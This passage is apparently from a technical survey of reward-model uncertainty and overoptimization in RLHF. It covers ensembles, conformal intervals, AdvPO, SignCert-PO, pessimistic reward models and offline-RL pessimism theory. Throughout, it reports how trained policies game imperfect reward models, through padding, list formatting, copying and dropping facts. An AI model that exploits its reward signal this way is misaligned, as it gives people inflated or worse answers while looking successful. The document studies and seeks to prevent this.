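AdvPO won every comparison, but on summaries much of its advantage came from having good reference answers. Its lead over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO was given the same answers, so 16 points is a fairer estimate of what the treatment of uncertainty contributed. On dialogue, where the reference answers varied in quality, the lead was about 10 points whether or not PPO had them.

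The last-layer estimate covers only uncertainty about the final weights. If the embedding does not distinguish a real citation from an invented one, a response full of invented citations gets a low $u$ because its embedding is close to those of training examples. Another problem is that the matrix $M$ counts each response separately, whereas the preference data only carry information about differences within a pair. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, length would count as well covered in $M$, even though no comparison showed whether people like long answers. The Bayesian estimator tested in *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by building its matrix from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair.

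### Prediction intervals and noisy ratings

Disagreement and novelty are both meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in people's judgements that remains however much data developers collect. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, estimate the spread of the ratings themselves, which includes this variation.

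Pan and colleagues were motivated by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and converts each score into an advantage, $(r_i - m)/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In the paper's example, four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8 and a padded, repetitive one scores 20. The padded answer raises the group mean to 9, so the concise answer gets an advantage of −0.15, while the padded one gets +1.66.

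The reward model predicts a range of quantiles of the rating and uses the median as the reward. Conformal prediction turns the quantiles into an interval. It uses a held-out set of rated responses to find how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval needs to contain the actual rating 90% of the time, then applies the same number to new responses. Dividing the interval's width by a constant from the normal distribution gives the estimated standard deviation of the noise, and squaring that gives the noise variance $v_i$. For normally distributed ratings, the estimate is twice the true standard deviation, so the method is conservative.

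The last step replaces GRPO's advantage with

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - m}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \max\big(0,\; s^2 - \bar v\big) + \zeta$$

where $\bar v$ is the average noise variance in the group, $S^2$ estimates how much the responses really differ in quality, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first factor is close to one for a reliable score and close to zero for a very noisy one.

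Suppose the noise variance in the example is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. The padded answer's advantage then falls from +1.66 to about +0.40, as intended. The concise answer's advantage worsens slightly, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the formula still uses the ordinary group mean, which the inflated score has pulled up. The method therefore greatly weakens the policy's incentive to imitate the padded answer but still discourages the concise one.

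Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three datasets of rated responses. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the predictions explained the ratings, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction.

| Dataset | Random half | Five-model-style deep ensemble | Best competing method | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
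| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The method identified reliable predictions better than any of its competitors, though usually by a small margin. Pan and colleagues also claim that it reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments test only rating prediction, not a policy trained with the new advantage. The method also needs numerical ratings, which ordinary comparison data do not provide.

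The 90% guarantee holds on average, for new responses from the same distribution as the held-out set. Optimization moves the policy away from that distribution, and the intervals need not widen as it does, so an unfamiliar response can get a narrow interval around a wrong prediction. Conversely, a familiar question on which people disagree gets a wide interval, and the policy learns less from it, even if the average rating is well established.

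### Which estimator to use

*RewardUQ* compares four estimators of epistemic uncertainty under the same conditions: several small output networks on a frozen model, an ensemble of adapters, random dropout of connections in a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian treatment of the final weights much like that of Zhang and colleagues. Its main score rises when a reward model ranks a pair correctly and the two responses' confidence intervals do not overlap, and falls when the model makes confident mistakes.

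The Bayesian estimator performed best in most settings but did worse than the small output networks when the training data was UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods that keep the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. When the starting model was a general-purpose language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network itself. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

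All of these results measure how well each estimator detects its own errors on ordinary pairs. The test responses were fixed, and none came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

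## What ensembles prevent and what they miss

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of reward model ensembles under optimization pressure, and the ensembles did very well. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues published more mixed results. They used human comparisons and found several errors that their ensembles did not remove.

### Five reward models and flipped labels

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Their gold model, which had 7 billion parameters and had been fitted to human preferences in an earlier project, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The researchers trained five proxies at each of three sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters) on these labels. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

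With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, neither the minimum rule nor the variance penalty showed overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The mean rule did equally well with clean labels but overoptimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong. At the largest n, ensembles raised the gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels.

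Those percentages depend on the gold score's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Win rates are easier to interpret, so the table gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's response got a higher gold score than a single reward model's, with 25% label noise.

| Method and proxy size | Mean rule | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
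| Best-of-12,500, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. Under best-of-n, most of the benefit came from using five models instead of one, and the penalty added 0.5 to 4 points. Under PPO, the penalty added 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest proxies, averaging without the penalty was hardly better than using a single model.

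Averaging helps partly because nobody knows in advance which single model to trust. Among the five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower loss did.

PPO was the harder test because, without a KL penalty, the cautious rules only slowed the decline in gold reward. Adding a small KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, stopped the decline without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, $\beta = 0.2$, and the policy then improved much less. In one run with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, and gold reward with the ensembles stayed close to its peak.

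With noisy labels, the variance across the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean score, but only about 20% when the objective included a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$. So the policy was moving toward outputs the members disagreed on, and the penalty mostly prevented this. Performance was not very sensitive to $\lambda$. Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

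The result depends on the gold model in two ways. First, random label flips suit an ensemble because they made its members disagree much more from the start, and the penalty lowers the reward where members disagree. Human annotators also make consistent mistakes, such as favouring confident or longer answers, and five models trained on such labels will learn the same mistake. Second, the gold score measures only what the gold model can detect. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a fluent answer that placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south. The policy trained on a single reward model gave a more accurate distance but kept repeating that the airport was a major hub.

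The PPO divergences in this study are also hard to compare with those in other papers. Coste and colleagues estimated KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio, which is accurate only when the two policies are similar. If the log-ratio were 10 on every response, this formula would give 50, but the true divergence would be 10.

### Human labels and different pretraining

Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning makes rather little difference, because every ensemble member starts from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining. They trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch, each with different starting weights and a different sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters).

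The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 26% if they did not.

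Each model also scored its own choices too highly, and models with the same pretraining shared much of this error. Summaries chosen from 64 candidates received an average score of 2.88 from the model that chose them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. If the last score is taken as the most accurate, models with the same pretraining shared just over half of the overestimate. For the 220-million-parameter models, the share was nearly three quarters. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed cannot detect this shared error.

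The researchers built ensembles of five from these models and measured how often the selected response beat one from the starting model, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. These results are for ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models, with best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for the assistant task.

| Task and ensemble | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
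| Summaries, same pretraining | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Assistant, different pretraining | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, same pretraining | 80.5% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on the assistant task. Ensembles did better, and varying their members' pretraining helped more than varying their fine-tuning. The cautious rules beat the plain mean only on summaries with the smaller reward models, and by about a point at most. The mean does not penalize disagreement, so penalizing disagreement probably was not the source of most of the benefit in these experiments.

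These comparisons give the ensemble five times the parameters of the single model, but the same tables allow a rough comparison at similar total size. With best-of-n, five differently pretrained models of 770 million parameters each, 3.9 billion in all, had a win rate of 85.0% on summaries with the mean rule, about the same as one model of 3 billion. On the assistant task their win rate was 79.2%, slightly above the single model's 77.9%. The five smaller models had a clearer lead in reinforcement learning on summaries with the weakest KL penalty, with an evaluator score of 2.04 against 1.73.

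Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward much harder than best-of-64 does, and it did lead to overoptimization even with ensembles. The clearest case is the assistant task with 220-million-parameter reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

| Reward used for training | Evaluator score, $\beta = 0.05$ | Evaluator score, $\beta = 0.025$ |
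|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Halving $\beta$ lowered the evaluator's score in every row of the table. Using reward models with different pretraining reduced the decline far more than subtracting the standard deviation did. When the pretraining differed, the subtraction doubled the decline, though this is only one comparison and may be chance. Coste and colleagues' conclusion that cautious rules practically eliminate overoptimization does not hold in this setting. With larger reward models, of 3 billion parameters, halving $\beta$ raised the evaluator's score in every case.

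The choice of evaluator also matters. The larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the comparisons, to judge which of two responses was better. The methods ranked much the same, but when PaLM 2 was the judge, more of the reinforcement learning runs got worse as they moved away from the reference model. A test that relies only on an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble members is likely to make the ensemble look better than it is.

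### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues searched the trained policies' responses for patterns that were rare in the human data, then tracked each pattern throughout training. They used the mean rule to combine 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining.

On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were formatted as lists, and the rate was the same for preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. News summaries, which were trained with a reward for factual consistency, became shorter and stopped including numbers, since a summary with fewer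 claims has fewer possible errors.

Policies trained on the individual members developed the same habits, so averaging had no independent errors to cancel. Lists are a partial exception, because only three of the five members pushed the share of lists to around 50%. A penalty on disagreement might have had some effect on lists, but the researchers tracked these habits only for the mean rule.

Five reward models can give similar scores to a response unlike anything they were trained on because they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work on classifiers, in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from the boundary, into regions where the reward models can share the same error.

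For example, suppose the summaries in the data are 20 to 50 words long, and people prefer longer ones within that range. Each of five reward models learns to add a fixed amount per word. These amounts average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.002 because the data has plenty of comparisons to learn the slope from. But quality actually falls beyond 50 words.

At 100 words, length contributes 5 points to the mean score, and the variance among the members is $(0.002 \times 100)^2 = 0.04$. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts 0.02 points. For a summary of $L$ words the penalized reward is

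$$0.05\,L - 0.5\,(0.002\,L)^2$$

and it keeps rising until $L = 12{,}500$. The disagreement measures how precisely the data determine the slope. It contains no information about whether a straight line is still the right shape beyond 50 words, because all five models assume that it is. More comparisons of 20- to 50-word summaries would make the slopes agree even better and the penalty even smaller.

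Different pretraining helps if it leads some ensemble members to extrapolate differently. It does not reliably do this when the members have similar architectures and are trained on similar web text and the same comparisons.

### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the distinction into a formula. Write the error of member $j$ on a response as $c + v_j$, where $c$ is common to all $k$ members and the $v_j$ are independent of $c$ and of one another. Then

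$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

where disagreement is the variance among the members' scores. The common error $c$ appears only in the first expression. Take five members with $\mathrm{Var}(v) = 1$. Their expected disagreement is 0.8 whatever the common error is. If there is no common error, the mean has an error variance of 0.2. If $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 1$, the variance is 1.2, six times as large, and the scores look no more uncertain than before.

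More elaborate statistics on the same scores would not reveal a bias that every member shares. Adding any function of the response, such as a bonus for length, to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore arise because people value the extra length or because every member is biased towards it. Afrin and Shihab conclude that telling these apart requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or an added assumption about how the errors arise.

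They also estimated, using a separate reward model for comparison, that a panel of four real evaluators supplied about as much information as 1.5 independent evaluators would. The true number may be higher, because any error in the comparison model is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole panel.

A second experiment avoided that problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test questions, and five evaluators chose one. The mean rule chose a correct solution for 10.0% of the questions. The minimum rule and the uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, which is one question more. The evaluator that had looked best beforehand did so for 7.5%. The small model solved only 3% of the problems on average, so a modest advantage for any of the rules could easily have gone unnoticed.

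*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the policy trained with the mean rule. The theorem assumes that each reward model is drawn independently from a random training process, and $\bar r$ denotes the average reward over all the models the process could produce. It compares the policies that solve the KL-penalized objective exactly.

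The first step bounds how much the true reward can change when one learned reward replaces another. For any two bounded rewards $r$ and $s$ with optimal policies $\pi_r$ and $\pi_s$,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r^*]\Big| \;\le\; C_\beta\, \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r-s)^2\big]}$$

where $C_\beta$ depends on the KL penalty and on the size of the rewards. The second step takes $r$ to be the mean of $k$ reward models and $s$ to be $\bar r$. The average of $k$ independent draws has an expected squared distance from $\bar r$ that shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, so the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Four times as many members halve the bound.

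If $\bar r$ equals the true reward, a large ensemble therefore gives a policy as good as one trained on the true reward. If $\bar r$ is biased, the ensemble converges just as reliably on the policy that is optimal for the biased reward. With many members, the variance penalty likewise converges to $\lambda$ times the variance of the training process, and the bias in $\bar r$ remains.

Which errors count as bias depends on what varies between training runs. If only the fine-tuning seed changes, the average reward $\bar r$ includes every quirk of the shared pretrained network. If the pretraining also varies, those quirks average out too, and the remaining bias comes from the comparisons, the architecture and the kind of text used in pretraining. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that varying the pretraining improved the results but did not eliminate the lists and long summaries.

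The theorem's guarantee is weak for small ensembles under heavy optimization. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, $C_\beta$ can be as large as $e^{2R/\beta}/\beta$. With $R = 1$, this is about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion when $\beta = 0.1$, where no feasible number of members would make the bound useful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, so how fast real ensembles converge is unknown.

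### A recent test with smaller members

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Reddit summaries and general instructions. One is an ensemble of three reward models, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their rewards from the mean. Each member is smaller than the single reward model that the other methods use, to keep the total size comparable. The other methods include AdvPO, from Zhang and colleagues, which penalizes unfamiliar embeddings, and the paper's own method, SignCert-PO.

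The figures are win rates against reference answers. For policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model; for larger policies, it was GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model.

| Task and policy | Starting model | Ordinary training | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
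| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summary rows. With Pythia 1B it left the policy well below its starting point, and using larger ensemble members did not fix this. On instructions, ordinary training made the policy worse. The ensemble prevented that but left the policy almost exactly where it started.

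This result is tentative. The ensemble had only three members, which Coste and colleagues found noticeably weaker than four, the last four ensemble figures come from a single run each, and the researchers were testing a rival method. Still, the result is far from a 75% improvement, which suggests that the earlier gains depended partly on giving every ensemble member as many parameters as the single model had.

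SignCert-PO also acts on uncertainty in the reward, but with one reward model. It modifies a variant of GRPO, in which the most damaging mistake is to put a response on the wrong side of its group's average. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the reward model's final weights would have to move before that happened:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|r_j - \bar r_{\text{group}}|}{\lVert e_j - \bar e_{\text{group}} \rVert}$$

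$e_j$ is the embedding of response $j$, and the bars mark group averages. A response has a small $\Delta_j$ if it scores only slightly above the average, or if it gets a high score by being very unlike the rest of its group. The method multiplies each response's influence on training by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which is close to one when the verdict is robust and negative when it is fragile.

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six rows. On Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. The method still needed a KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

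### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

The strongest evidence that caution can be built into the reward itself comes from a method with no ensemble and no separate uncertainty estimate. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to lower the scores of the responses that it would select. Among all the reward models that explain the comparisons well, they look for the one that gives its own favourites the smallest lead:

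$$\min_r\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{best-of-}n(r)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

$\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In each round, the starting model generates 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model selects the one with the highest score. A training step then lowers that response's score relative to an ordinary response, while the loss term preserves the rankings that the human comparisons support. Lowering a high score that many comparisons support would contradict the data and increase the loss, so training mainly lowers high scores that lack this support.

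These methods usually have to train an opposing policy at the same time, which tends to be unstable. Best-of-n avoids this because, by definition, it picks the highest-scoring response from a given set of samples.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both the policy and the reward model. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged each summary against a human-written one.

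| Reward model used in PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% at a divergence of 9.2 | 7.2% at 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% at 11.6 | 40.8% at 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, but the pessimistic one did not, even at a divergence ten times that of the penalized runs. No ensemble result comes close to this, and Coste and colleagues still needed a small KL penalty under PPO. But an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so on this measure the pessimistic model made the penalty unnecessary without making the summaries noticeably better. In direct comparisons, the pessimistic model's policy beat six alternatives, including the starting model, between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

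The pessimistic model had a clearer lead in a second test, which asked for positive endings to film reviews. Its policy scored 98.3 for positive sentiment, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. The evaluation was exact because the model that measured sentiment had also labelled the comparisons. However, positive sentiment is a far simpler target than a good summary.

With best-of-n sampling, the advantage over the ordinary reward model was largest with the least optimization. The win rate was 38.2% against 28.4% at n = 16, and 36.8% against 34.2% at n = 128. The ordinary reward model was still improving over that range, so these runs provide little evidence about what happens after it peaks.

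Xu and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the preference data cover, provided that some setting of the reward model reproduces the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient, which is small when the comparisons represent a policy's responses well. The PPO result is far outside this guarantee, since best-of-64 stays within 3.2 nats of the model it samples from and the successful policy had a divergence of 114. If the comparisons do not cover a policy's responses at all, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

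## What offline reinforcement learning says about thin data

The coverage coefficient in Xu and colleagues' theorem comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn a good policy from a fixed dataset of past decisions. A hospital, for example, may have years of records on treatments and outcomes but cannot try untested treatments on patients to fill the gaps. The same limit applies to preference training once developers stop collecting labels. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have tried both penalizing uncertainty and restricting the policy to choices the data supports, mostly on simulated robots and video games, and have worked out what a cautious estimate can guarantee.

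### How an overestimate feeds on itself

In the general problem, an agent in each state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the dataset, which could be an expert, a beginner, a program or some mixture. The dataset contains no direct evidence about actions that the behaviour policy never took.

The value function $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. Each further step multiplies the later rewards by a discount $\gamma$ slightly below one. Q-learning, the standard way to estimate this function, repeats the Bellman update:

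$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the dataset, but the value of the next state comes from the current estimate of $Q$. The maximum runs over all actions, including those the behaviour policy never took.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it walks and then finds itself in the same state again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. The dataset contains only walking, but the neural network that represents $Q$ also gives a value for jumping, and it happens to put that value 5% above the value of walking. The update for walking then becomes

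$$Q(\text{walk}) \;\leftarrow\; 1 + 0.99 \times 1.05 \times Q(\text{walk})$$

The estimate starts at the correct value of 100, rises to 105 after one update, and reaches about 6,000 after a hundred. The data contains no jumps that could correct it. If the maximum were taken only over walking, the estimate would stay at 100.

A robot that was free to act would try jumping and get a poor reward, and the estimate would fall. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested how much this freedom matters. They trained two agents at the same time on the same experience with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but only one chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on an expert's data, it soon moved away from the expert's actions and its value estimates diverged.

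Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained an agent on expert data from a simulated running robot. The estimated values were large and positive, while the actual returns were negative. A larger dataset of the same kind did not close the gap.

### Measuring coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the coverage coefficient for preference training as the average ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the model that produced the data:

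$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

For a single prompt, this is the sum of $\pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ over all responses. Subtracting one gives the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues use as a penalty. Suppose there are only two actions, and the behaviour policy took the common one 99% of the time and the rare one 1%.

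| Policy | Calculation | $C(\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the behaviour policy | $0.99^2/0.99 + 0.01^2/0.01$ | 1 |
| Always the common action | $1/0.99$ | 1.01 |
| Each action half the time | $0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01$ | 25.3 |
| Always the rare action | $1/0.01$ | 100 |

If each recorded reward has variance $\sigma^2$ and the dataset has $N$ records, an estimate of the policy's average reward has a variance of about $\sigma^2 C(\pi)/N$, where $C(\pi)$ is the coefficient. With 10,000 records, the policy that always takes the rare action is therefore about as hard to evaluate as if there were only 100 records, which is the number of times the rare action appears.

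### Covering every policy or only a good one

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that choosing the action with the highest average observed reward is unsafe even when the best action makes up most of the dataset. In their example, the best action always yields a reward of 0.5. Every other action yields 1 with a probability of 25% and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.25 on average. If the dataset contains ten of these other actions once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them yielded 1. That action's observed average is then twice that of the best action, and collecting more records of the best action doesn't change this.

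Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. The same data produce the estimates and determine which action looks best, so the chosen action tends to be one whose estimate is too high. This happens even when the estimate for every action is unbiased.

A lower confidence bound does. It subtracts from each estimate a margin $b(a)$ that shrinks as the number of records of that action, $N(a)$, grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

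$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that some estimate is off by more than its margin. In the example, suppose the dataset has 1,000 records of the best action and one of each of the other ten, and $\delta = 0.05$. The margin is 0.06 for the best action and 1.74 for each of the others. The best action then scores 0.44, while a rare action that paid 1 scores −0.74.

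The reason this works takes only a few lines. Suppose every estimate $\hat r(a)$ is within $b(a)$ of the true reward $r^*(a)$. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $a^\dagger$ any action one would like to do as well as. If $\hat a$ has the highest estimate, then

$$r^*(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^\dagger) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; r^*(a^\dagger) - b(a^\dagger) - b(\hat a)$$

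The last term is the margin of whichever action came out on top, and luck may have put a barely tested one there. To keep this term small, the data must cover every action that might be chosen. If $\hat a$ instead has the highest lower bound, then

$$r^*(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^\dagger) - b(a^\dagger) \;\ge\; r^*(a^\dagger) - 2\,b(a^\dagger)$$

The bound on the loss depends only on the margin of $a^\dagger$, however thin the data are for other actions. Since $a^\dagger$ appears about $N/C$ times in $N$ records, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of always choosing $a^\dagger$, the loss is at most about $\sqrt{2C\log(2A/\delta)/N}$.

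A guarantee of the first kind depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy considered. In the two-action example, that coefficient is 100 even if the common action is the good one. A guarantee of the second kind depends only on the coefficient of the policy to be matched, here 1.01. It holds for any choice of that policy, so a pessimistic method does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues point out that it also never does much worse than the model that produced the data, whose coefficient is 1.

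Jin and colleagues extend the argument to problems with many steps. Working back from the last step, their method applies the Bellman update, subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the result, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. With high probability, the loss compared with the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

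where $H$ is the number of steps. Again the margins count only along the path that the optimal policy would take. In problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the margin has the same form as the last-layer uncertainty of Zhang and colleagues. Jin and colleagues also prove that, up to factors of the number of features and steps, no method can do better from the same data. Their policy has no obligation to stay close to the behaviour policy.

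The result depends on the margin being at least as large as the actual error for all states and actions at once. Disagreement in an ensemble can be smaller than the error, as in the earlier example of five reward models that all reward length.

Plain imitation is an alternative to pessimism when the best action makes up more than half of the dataset, because one can then pick the most common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected loss of this method falls exponentially with the number of records, $N$. When the best action makes up 80% of the data, 100 records bring the bound on this loss to about 2 in 10 billion, whereas the guarantee for the lower confidence bound method shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. Imitation fails completely if the most common action is a bad one.

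Multiplying the uncertainty penalty by a constant connects the two approaches. The rule picks the action with the highest estimated reward when the constant is zero, but as the constant becomes very large, it imitates the data by picking the most common action, whatever its reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in problems with a single state, no one value of the constant is optimal for both good and mediocre data. With two or more states, a lower confidence bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors for both.

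### From rewards to comparisons

The argument for pessimism also holds for preference data, which contain comparisons instead of recorded rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in a reward model with a fixed embedding and unknown final weights. They construct a case in which the usual maximum-likelihood reward model leads to a bad choice however many comparisons people make.

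The case has four possible responses and two relevant features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Role in $n$ comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | Compared with $y_2$ in all but one |
| $y_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | Appears in every comparison |
| $y_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | Compared with $y_2$ once |
| $y_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | Never appears |

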